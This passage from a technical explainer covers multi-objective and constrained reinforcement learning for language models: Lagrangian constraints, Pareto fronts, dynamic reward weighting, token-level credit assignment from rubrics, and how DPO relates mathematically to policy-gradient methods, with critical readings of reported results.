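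In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to training language models on human feedback. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. The policy maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Human evaluators found the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. Dai and colleagues also report that adjusting the multiplier during training balanced the two goals better than a fixed trade-off.

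The original aim was for every response to meet the safety condition, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so the constraint applies to the average cost instead. An average can hide serious failures. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors to this approach. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

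The multiplier can also become unstable. It adds up past violations, so it is highest just as the policy reaches the floor. If brevity takes 20 batches to climb from 70% to 90%, the multiplier in the example gains about 1.0. If 95% of answers are then short enough, the multiplier takes 40 batches to lose that much, and during that time the policy favors brevity more than the floor requires. If no policy can meet the floor, the multiplier keeps rising. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that methods of this kind often oscillate or fail to enforce the constraint, and proposes an alternative with closed-form updates.

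*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive, and divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from producing very large updates.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent version, Constrained GRPO. Each response gets a 1 for a constraint it violates and a 0 for one it meets, so the developer can state the limit as a rate, such as violations in at most 1% of responses. The weights on the main reward and the constraints always add up to 1, so as the weight on a violated constraint rises, the weight on the main reward falls, and the constraint can dominate the update if necessary.

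Constrained GRPO standardises the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. Girgis and colleagues argue that standardising the total instead makes every term depend on every multiplier, because all the terms share a denominator. But within one group, a shared denominator only rescales the whole update. A more important problem with adding the terms before standardising is that a rare violation has little influence, because its cost varies little within the group. Standardising each term first fixes this. Even without that fix, the multiplier would rise until the policy met the limit, so adding first should mainly delay enforcement.

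Girgis and colleagues compared the two versions in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and could step on lava or run its battery low in no more than 1% of cases. They found that training was more stable when they standardised first. They also report better adherence to constraints in a driving simulation and on mathematics problems, with task performance as good as before or better.

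### The Pareto front

Changing a weight, a gate or a floor moves the policy from one trade-off to another. One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable policies that no other attainable policy dominates. Improving a policy on the front on one criterion means making it worse on another.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common argument that fixed weights can't reach the whole Pareto front. With two criteria, all outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum moves this line outwards as far as it can go while still touching the set of attainable outcomes. In that position, the line can touch the set where its edge bulges outwards but not inside a dent, so no fixed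 weights lead to the outcomes there.

Consider three policies:

| Policy | Correct | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 90% |
| C | 40% | 40% |

Neither A nor B dominates C, but no choice of weights would select C. If the weights add up to 1, C's weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of A and B always scores at least 0.5.

This changes if the policy can randomise. Answering like A half the time and like B the other half gives averages of 50% on both criteria, which beats C. A language model already samples its responses, and its average score is linear in their probabilities:

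$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, c_k(x, y)\Big]$$

If a developer mixes policies A and B in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the average score on each criterion $k$ is $\alpha J_k(\pi_A) + (1-\alpha) J_k(\pi_B)$. The attainable set therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it is convex. Because it is convex, every point on its Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of the criteria. A model that picks one token at a time can in principle represent such a mixture, because any distribution over responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

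Lu and colleagues also point out that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way, but such a relation can still produce a convex set of outcomes. Their objection applies to a network too small to represent the mixture, and gradient training may fail to find the best policy even when one exists. Changing the criteria's weights during training doesn't necessarily solve either problem.

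Fixed weights have a different weakness on straight parts of the front. With equal weights, every mixture of A and B has the same weighted sum, 0.5. With slightly more weight on correctness, the best policy is pure A, and with slightly more on brevity, it is pure B. Weights therefore can't hold the policy at a chosen point between the two, but a floor can. For example, requiring at least 50% of responses to be brief selects the equal mixture. A KL penalty also helps, because it gives each set of weights a single best policy, which changes smoothly as the weights change.

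Randomising improves average scores, but each response can still do badly on one criterion, as when a user gets either a long correct answer or a short wrong one. A developer who wants every response to do reasonably well on both criteria can reward that directly, for example by using the lower of the two scores as the reward.

### Using the front to adjust training

Lu and colleagues' first method measures progress by *hypervolume*, the area (or volume, with more than two criteria) that a set of outcomes dominates above a chosen reference point. With the reference point at zero, outcomes of (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.7) dominate an area of 0.44. Adding (0.7, 0.5) increases the area to 0.48, a contribution of 0.04.

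After each update, the method evaluates the policy on a validation set, calculates its contribution $\Delta\text{HV}$ and multiplies the next batch's rewards by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV})$$

The multiplier is 0.5 if the policy adds nothing to the front and 0.56 in the example.

This method multiplies the whole reward by one number, so it leaves the relative weights unchanged, although Lu and colleagues call it weight adaptation. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the multiplier. With REINFORCE or RLOO, the multiplier changes only the size of the step.

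The results are consistent with a small effect or none. Lu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tried three sets of starting weights with each of three algorithms. Average accuracy on the fronts was higher with the multiplier in seven of the nine comparisons, but the average gain was about half a point. Under GRPO, where the multiplier should do nothing, accuracy changed by −0.7 to 1.8 points and average length by up to 82 tokens, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

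Their second method does change the relative weights. It computes the gradient of each criterion's average score, $\nabla J_i$, and updates the weights by

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \exp(\eta I_i/\mu)}{\sum_k w_k \exp(\eta I_k/\mu)}, \qquad I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. $I_i$ is large if the policy can still improve a lot on criterion $i$, or if improving it also helps the others. A saturated criterion has a gradient near zero and loses weight relative to the rest. To save computation, Lu and colleagues used gradients from only the middle layers of the network.

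| Algorithm and weights | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best fixed weights for accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| GRPO, gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE, best fixed weights for accuracy | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| REINFORCE, gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO, best fixed weights for accuracy | 83.0% | 824 | 0.940 |
| RLOO, gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

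Each row averages the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front, so it doesn't describe a single finished model. The reductions in length are larger than the apparent noise, and accuracy fell only under RLOO. It is less clear why responses were shorter than with fixed weights, since the weight on conciseness dropped from a third to about 0.2, with most of the difference going to accuracy. Conciseness may have been easy enough to learn at the lower weight. On two other 8-billion-parameter models, from Mistral and Meta, shorter responses consistently came with lower accuracy, and the methods helped little.

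In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) start with a smoothed version of the hypervolume multiplier. They also train with GRPO, so the same cancellation should occur. In a second stage, they rank the responses in each group by dominance. Responses that no other response dominates share the top rank, and the developer's weights adjust advantages only within a rank.

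They report better trade-offs between accuracy and tool use than with fixed weights, on mathematics and on questions that require several searches. However, ranking individual responses by dominance can fail to reflect which criterion matters more. A wrong answer that uses few tools isn't dominated by a correct answer that uses more, so both can receive the top rank. A weighted sum that favours accuracy would score the correct answer clearly higher.

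### Moving weight away from mastered criteria

Three methods from 2026 use the scores to reduce the weight on criteria that the policy has nearly mastered. They need no extra gradients, so they add little computation.

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), from He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a criterion's scores across the batch divided by their mean. Each criterion's weight is its share of the total:

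$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_j \text{CV}_j}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

For a yes-or-no criterion with pass rate $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. It is 3 when 10% of responses pass, 1 when half pass and about 0.1 when 99% pass. The weights can apply either to the raw scores before GRPO or to the standardised scores in GDPO.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SA-MRPO, which measures saturation directly. For each criterion, it calculates how far the batch average is from the lowest possible score, as a fraction $s_k$ of the range between the lowest and highest scores. It multiplies the developer's weight on each standardised score by $(1 - s_k)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is the same as GDPO, and a larger $\gamma$ moves weight away from saturated criteria more strongly.

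Focal Reward applies a similar factor to every item in a rubric. It estimates saturation separately for each prompt, giving more influence to the responses with the highest rewards. If $P_k$ is this estimate, the new weights are proportional to

$$w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^\gamma$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\gamma$ is normally 2. The method rescales the weights to keep their total unchanged.

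The table shows the weight each rule would give the raw score on a yes-or-no criterion, relative to the weight at a 50% pass rate. It assumes large groups, the same pass rate on every prompt, and saturation equal to the pass rate.

| Pass rate | GDPO | GDPO with SAW | SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | Focal Reward, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
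| 90% | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 5.03 | 0.51 | 0.27 | under 0.001 |

All three rules remove GDPO's extra emphasis on rare failures. In the earlier warfarin example, brevity outweighed completeness under GDPO because nearly every response was short enough. If the whole batch had the same pass rates, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ would put the criteria back in the developer's order, with effective weights of 0.59 for correctness, 0.36 for completeness and 0.10 for brevity. A judge's mistake on a criterion that nearly every response meets would also matter much less.

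He and colleagues tested SAW on the tool-calling task from *GDPO*. The table gives accuracy on a later version of the function-calling benchmark.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.6% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.6% |

SAW scored 0.1 to 1.0 points higher in all four comparisons, but the scores are averages over four evaluation runs, which don't account for differences between training runs. The policy mastered the correctness reward by about step 30 and the format reward later, so SAW moved weight towards format, although a criterion the policy has yet to master isn't necessarily more important.

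Wang and colleagues compared several methods for training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics, with rewards for correctness and length. The table gives averages across four benchmarks and two or three training runs per method, with standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
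| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| Focal Reward, adapted | 45.3% ± 2.7 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

SA-MRPO was 7.3 points more accurate than GDPO, but its responses were 76% longer. Some of the gain probably came from relaxing the length criterion. A lower fixed weight or a gate might have relaxed it too, but the comparison includes neither. Length can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO's responses were almost as long as SA-MRPO's and far less accurate. SA-MRPO's 2.5-point lead over SAW is too small to be convincing with so few runs.

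In other experiments, with one training run per setting, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics but exceeded the length limit more often in 10 of them. On coding, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks but produced programs with more errors on three of the four. In both domains, it improved on the harder criterion partly by sacrificing performance on the easier one.

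The best evidence for changing weights during training with long rubrics comes from Huang and colleagues. They trained three Qwen models with Focal Reward and with fixed weights, which were either equal or chosen by GPT-4o. Focal Reward raised average scores on six benchmarks, including HealthBench and GPQA, by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the better fixed-weight average. It worked almost equally well whether it started from equal weights or GPT-4o's, and the two versions beat the better fixed-weight result in 35 of 36 comparisons.

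Huang and colleagues also grouped the rubric items by how well the original model satisfied them. For the 7-billion-parameter model on general prompts, the pass rate on hard items was 47.4% with Focal Reward and 39.2% with fixed weights. On easy items, the rates were 88.2% and 88.6%, respectively. Average response length fell from 1,351 to 1,083 tokens, so the improvement on hard items did not come from longer responses.

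Freezing the weights that Focal Reward calculated at the start of training lowered the average score on four general benchmarks from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal fixed weights. When the weights were updated but the saturation estimate counted every response equally, the score was 46.7. Most of the gain therefore depended on both updating the weights and estimating saturation from the best responses. SA-MRPO estimates saturation with a plain average, so it may miss some of this gain on rubrics.

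A low score can also mean that a criterion is impossible to meet or that the judge is wrong. If a judge never accepts a valid answer to one item, saturation stays at zero and the item keeps its full weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may not be able to reach the maximum score. Their method was also sensitive to corrupted length rewards.

*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite rule to train models that play characters. It forecasts each criterion's score from its recent trend and gives the most weight to the criterion that most exceeds its forecast. Liao and colleagues reason that the criterion improving fastest is currently the easiest to learn. The method also ignores some responses that do poorly on this criterion but well on others. They report better results than GRPO on most measures, so giving the most weight to the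 hardest remaining criterion isn't the only approach that can work.

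## Which part of a response earned the score

Weights, gates and floors determine how much each criterion counts towards the reward. RLOO and GRPO then apply the result evenly to every token, so a sentence that broke a criterion becomes more likely if the response scored above the group average. Several methods from 2026 use the separate verdict on each rubric criterion to assign credit to particular passages.

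### One advantage for every token

Mishra and colleagues state the problem as a theorem. If the reward arrives only at the end of a response and the algorithm doesn't discount it, the advantage at token $t$ of response $i$ is

$$A_i(t) = r_i - \bar r \quad \text{for every } t$$

No reward is given before the last token, so the reward still to come is $r_i$ at every position. The whole group also shares one baseline, so every token in a response has the same advantage. This also holds for RLOO, whose baseline differs between responses but not between tokens.

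Suppose a response to the warfarin question is "No, ibuprofen raises your risk of bleeding. Take aspirin instead." It meets the criterion of advising against ibuprofen, which has a weight of 0.6, but fails the criterion of recommending a safe painkiller, which has a weight of 0.4, because aspirin isn't safe with warfarin. The response therefore scores 0.6. If half the group meets each criterion, the group mean is 0.5, so both sentences get an advantage of 0.1 and the update makes the dangerous advice to take aspirin more likely. With equal weights, the advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from either sentence.

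Uniform credit still gives the correct gradient on average. Responses that recommend aspirin score lower than similar ones that recommend paracetamol, so over many samples the policy learns to avoid aspirin. But the gradient is noisy, because the update to each sentence also depends on how good the rest of the response is. The noise is usually worse for longer responses.

Mishra and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight responses. At every group size, the responses' contributions to the gradient had an effective rank of about 2, meaning they lay mostly along two directions. The researchers suggest that uniform credit is partly responsible, but they didn't compare it with token-level credit. The similarity between responses to the same prompt could also produce this pattern.

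### Tying feedback to a passage

A single overall score doesn't show which sentence was responsible for it, but a verdict on one criterion often depends on one passage. In the warfarin example, the ibuprofen verdict depends on the first sentence and the painkiller verdict on the second.

Wu and colleagues used this idea in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), before rubric training became common. People marked specific faults, such as a false sentence or an irrelevant part of one. Separate reward models then covered different kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and missing information, and the policy received a reward after each segment, such as a sentence. The method, Fine-Grained RLHF, improved long-form question answering and reduced toxic text in both automatic and human evaluations. Developers could also change the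 model's behaviour by combining the reward models differently.

Marking faults by hand takes a lot of work. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) instead trains a separate model to estimate how relevant each token is to each criterion, and combines the resulting token-level advantages with the usual response-level advantage. The three methods below need no extra trained model.

### CoCA: using the policy's own predictions

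Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, first work out how much credit each criterion deserves and then decide which tokens should receive it. If response $i$ has a verdict $c_{ik}$ on criterion $k$, the group's average verdict is $\bar c_k$ and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, the credit is

$$A_{ik} = w_k\,(c_{ik} - \bar c_k)$$

These credits add up to the response's ordinary advantage, without division by the standard deviation. In the example, the response earns +0.3 for its advice on ibuprofen and −0.2 for recommending aspirin.

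To locate the relevant tokens, CoCA adds one criterion to the prompt and runs the policy over the same response again. At each position $t$, it measures how much the criterion changes the policy's predictions for the next token. The measure, $d_{ik,t}$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed upper limit. For a response of $T$ tokens, the token weights and final advantages are

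$$\omega_{ik,t} = T\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{ik,t}}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{\beta d_{ik,u}}}, \qquad A_{i,t} = \sum_k A_{ik}\,\omega_{ik,t}$$

The weights average 1, so the method redistributes each criterion's credit among tokens without changing its total or sign. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the credit on fewer tokens. To save computation, CoCA applies these weights only to the two criteria whose credits are largest in absolute value, and spreads the credit for the others evenly across tokens.

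Suppose the two sentences are equally long, and each criterion's divergence is 0.2 throughout the sentence relevant to it and 0.1 throughout the other. With $\beta = 5$, the weights are 1.24 and 0.76. The advice on ibuprofen gets an advantage of 0.22 and the advice to take aspirin gets −0.02, so the update now makes the aspirin sentence slightly less likely.

Zhu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the medical and science questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*. They used groups of eight responses, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks and includes two other policies.

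| Policy | Untrained | Rubric GRPO, uniform credit | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 60.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.9% | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Olmo3-7B | 34.8% | 40.2% | 41.5% |

With Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation of the average over three training runs was about 0.2 points for each method, so the 4.2-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A bias in the judge doesn't explain it either. The gain was still 3.4 points when a different judge scored the same answers, and accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, rose from 73.8% to 77.6%.

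CoCA also did better than uniform credit on individual criteria. On the medical test questions, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria that the original model had failed, compared with 36.7% under uniform credit. It failed 8.6% of the criteria that the original model had met, compared with 10.8%.

CoCA's average gain was about 5.5 points on the medical benchmarks and 2.5 on the science ones. Some of the medical gain may come from length, since CoCA's medical answers became substantially longer than those from uniform credit. Length can't explain the science gain, because CoCA's science answers were shorter than those from uniform credit in the second half of training.

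The extra computation lengthened each training step by only 3.8%, from 336 to 349 seconds, because generating and judging responses took up most of the time.

### Why not imitate a policy that sees the rubric?

A policy usually writes better answers when given the rubric, so another option is to train it to make the same predictions without the rubric. Zhu and colleagues found that this self-distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 55.3% to 50.4%. Adding it to rubric GRPO lowered the average from 60.3% to 56.7%.

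Imitating a better policy can reduce the reward. Suppose three possible next tokens earn 1, 0.5 and 0. The ordinary policy chooses them with probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%, and the policy that sees the rubric chooses them with probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65%. The second policy has the higher average reward, 0.325 compared with 0.275. But a small step towards it mainly takes probability from the token that earns 0.5, and about 80% of that goes to the token that earns 0, so the average reward falls.

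*Using Experience Twice* (2026) proposes a related method that adds a correction to each token's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, \text{rubric}, y_{i,<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\big]$$

A token gains credit if seeing the rubric makes that token more likely, whether or not the response met the criteria. On average, the correction pushes the policy in the same direction as a small amount of self-distillation, so it could cause the same problem if $\alpha$ is too large. CoCA avoids this by using the rubric only to distribute credit among tokens and using the judge's verdicts to set the credit's sign.

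### V-Rubrics: credit up to the cited sentence

In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) use quotations from the judge to decide which tokens receive each criterion's score. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images, using criteria for visual accuracy, reasoning and following instructions. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict and quotes the sentence that supports it. The algorithm finds the closest match to the quotation in the response, then applies that criterion's standardised score to every token up to the end of the matching sentence. If it can't find a match, it applies the score to the whole response. A separate score for the final answer carries half of the total weight and always applies to every token.

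Crediting everything before the cited sentence is justified because a token can affect only what comes after it. Once a sentence has settled a verdict, later tokens can't change it, so removing their credit for it reduces noise without biasing the gradient. In the warfarin example, without standardisation, the first sentence gets $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ and the aspirin sentence gets −0.2. A perfect value model would give the same numbers if half of all responses that begin this way go on to recommend a safe painkiller. The argument fails if later text could still change the verdict, for example by contradicting the cited sentence.

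The measured benefit of this localisation is small. On four benchmark scores covering general and academic questions, the averages were:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.93 |
| GRPO, final answer only | 66.25 |
| GRPO, answer and rubric in one reward | 67.74 |
| Separate criteria, credit up to the cited sentence | 68.04 |

Most of the improvement over answer-only training came from adding the rubric. The last 0.30 points combine the effects of localising credit and standardising each criterion separately, which Tian and colleagues don't test individually. The full method also used a different batch size from the answer-only run. The full method beat answer-only GRPO by 0.51 points on seven other scores for visual mathematics, charts and logic.

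Tian and colleagues don't report how much compute this adds, but the judge has to write more when it quotes evidence. They allowed it up to 8,192 tokens per verdict in that case, compared with eight when it only had to give a score.

### DRACO: steps in long tasks

Uniform credit is a bigger problem for agents, which may take dozens of actions before they receive a score. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each step, where a step is one turn in which the agent writes a block of code. A judge writes criteria for each task after seeing the agent's attempts, and the method keeps only the criteria that at least one attempt failed. The judge then marks each attempt against the remaining criteria and cites the steps responsible for each verdict.

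The quality of a step, $Q_j$, is the share of the verdicts citing it that are passes. A step with no citations gets the average quality of the cited steps. If the whole attempt has a positive advantage $A_i$, the step's weight $w_j$ is $Q_j$, and if the advantage is negative, the weight is $1 - Q_j$. Each token in the step then gets

$$a_j = A_i\,\frac{N w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all steps. The total credit is the same as under GRPO, and a step can't gain influence by being longer.

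Unlike CoCA, DRACO never gives a step credit with the opposite sign to the whole attempt's. If the two warfarin sentences were steps of equal length, the first would get 0.2 and the second zero. The update would no longer push up the probability of the advice to take aspirin, but it wouldn't push it down either.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. Only the comparison run in the second row of the table used AppWorld's own success tests as a reward. The table gives success rates on AppWorld's normal and challenge test sets and on the banking part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that the model didn't train on.

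| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| GRPO on AppWorld's tests | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Task-specific rubrics | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Task-specific rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

With task-specific rubrics, step credit added 3.2, 2.2 and 0.7 points. With a fixed rubric, it added 0.8 points on the normal set and lowered the other two scores. This is partly because the method can favour some steps over others only when an attempt has both passes and failures. With the fixed rubric, 76% of attempts lacked that mix, compared with 48% under DRACO. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

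With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, writing the rubrics, scoring the attempts and assigning credit cost $1,607 over 100 training steps. Using the policy as its own judge cut this to $316, but success on the normal test set fell to 81.1%.

### Does the credit land in the right place?

A judge can reach the right verdict and still cite the wrong passage. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better task performance doesn't prove that their method credits the right steps. There is also little evidence for each step, since the median step has only one citation. In one attempt they describe, two of the seven steps received the highest quality score only because of a broad criterion that cited six steps. Repeating the training with shuffled citations would show whether the cited locations matter.

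It is also hard to tie a penalty for missing content to a specific part of the response. If an answer never mentions the signs of bleeding, the judge has no sentence to quote, and V-Rubrics may have to spread the penalty over the whole response. CoCA could handle this better, because adding the criterion should change the policy's predictions at the points where it would have mentioned those signs.

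CoCA has the most direct evidence on whether credit goes to the relevant part of a response. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mark the words relevant to the criterion in 1,000 criterion-response pairs, and checked 200 of the pairs themselves. The average divergence was higher on the marked words in 988 pairs, but it was at least twice as high in only 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the science pairs. The method therefore usually gives more credit to the relevant words, but still gives a lot to other text.

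They also changed how CoCA distributes credit and retrained Qwen3-8B:

| Distribution of credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| CoCA | 64.5% |
| Same token weights for every criterion | 61.7% |
| Uniform | 60.3% |
| Weights based only on the chosen token's change in probability | 54.2% |
| CoCA's weights, randomly shuffled | 53.1% |

Shuffling the weights left the model worse than before training, so badly placed credit can do more harm than uniform credit. The size of the drop is surprising because random shuffling gives every token an average weight of 1, so the average update should be about the same as with uniform credit. The damage must therefore come mainly from added noise. Zhu and colleagues repeated only the CoCA and uniform runs with other random seeds, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

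## How preference-based optimisation differs mathematically

Policy-gradient methods need a score for every response, while preference-based optimisation needs only labelled pairs. DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as the policy-gradient methods, and its updates also raise the probability of one response relative to another. The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each pair.

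### From labelled pairs to the DPO loss

Most preference-based methods assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r$, and a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Lambda\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \Lambda(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A reward gap of 0 between two responses gives a 50% probability of preferring the first, a gap of 1 in its favour gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

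Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its original form, uses this model in two stages. It fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy on that reward with a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the first stage. The best policy under the penalised objective is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

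$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts their rewards. A policy's own probabilities therefore imply a reward gap, the *implicit margin*:

$$\Delta_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

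Here $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the other. Putting this margin into the Bradley–Terry model and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \Lambda(\Delta_\theta)\big]$$

In the first warfarin example, the reference model gave response A a probability of 25% and response B 75%, and their rewards were 0.8 and 0.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives A 47.5%. The implicit margin is then $0.1\,[\log(47.5/25) - \log(52.5/75)] = 0.1$, which equals the reward gap. B is still more probable even though the margin favours A, because the margin measures change from the reference model.

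In the standard procedure, the developer samples two responses to each prompt from the reference model, has people label which one they prefer, and minimises the loss on this fixed dataset. If the developer instead uses a public dataset whose responses came from a model that is unavailable, they first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, so that it resembles the model that produced them.

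The gradient step that reduces the loss is

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\Lambda(-\Delta_\theta)\,\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $s(y)$ is again the direction that makes $y$ more probable. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, the margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of $\beta/2$. The weight falls to $0.05\beta$ at a margin of 3 and rises to $0.95\beta$ at a margin of −3, so training concentrates on pairs whose margin has the wrong sign.

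The weight on a preference pair in DPO's gradient never reaches zero, so if each pair has one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the true reward gap. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limitation for a broad family of losses that includes DPO. Under mild assumptions, minimising such a loss can't improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. The best policy under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also differs from the reference model unless every response has the same reward, so this result isn't a reason to prefer that method.

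### One form for both families

As shown earlier, the RLOO gradient is the average of $(r_i - r_j)(s_i - s_j)$ over pairs of responses, up to a constant factor. Using the group mean as the baseline changes only the constant. DPO's gradient contains the same difference, $s_i - s_j$, so one can compare the methods by the weight each puts on a pair. The table leaves out constants, clipping, division by length and GDPO's batch step.

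| Method | Weight on a pair | What the weight depends on |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | $r_i - r_j$ | The two rewards |
| GRPO | $(r_i - r_j)/\sigma$ | The two rewards and the spread of rewards in the group |
| GDPO | $\sum_k w_k (c_{ik} - c_{jk})/\sigma_k$ | The two sets of scores and the spread on each criterion |
| DPO, $i$ preferred | $\beta\,\Lambda(-\Delta_{ij})$ | The two responses' probabilities under the policy and the reference model |

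In the group with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, RLOO weights the pair with rewards 1.0 and 0.2 twice as heavily as the pair with 1.0 and 0.6. DPO initially weights the two pairs equally.

Adding the KL penalty brings the two families closer. If the penalty is part of the reward, the policy-gradient weight becomes

$$(r_i - r_j) - \Delta_{ij}$$

DPO's weight, averaged over labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, is

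$$\beta\,\big[\Lambda(r_i - r_j) - \Lambda(\Delta_{ij})\big]$$

Both weights are zero when the implicit margin equals the reward gap, so the two methods have the same ideal solution. When the gap and the margin are small, the bracket is about a quarter of their difference, so on pairs from the current policy the average DPO update is nearly proportional to the policy gradient. DPO gives relatively less weight to larger gaps. At the start of training, raising the reward gap from 0.1 to 4 multiplies the policy-gradient weight by 40 but DPO's by only 19.

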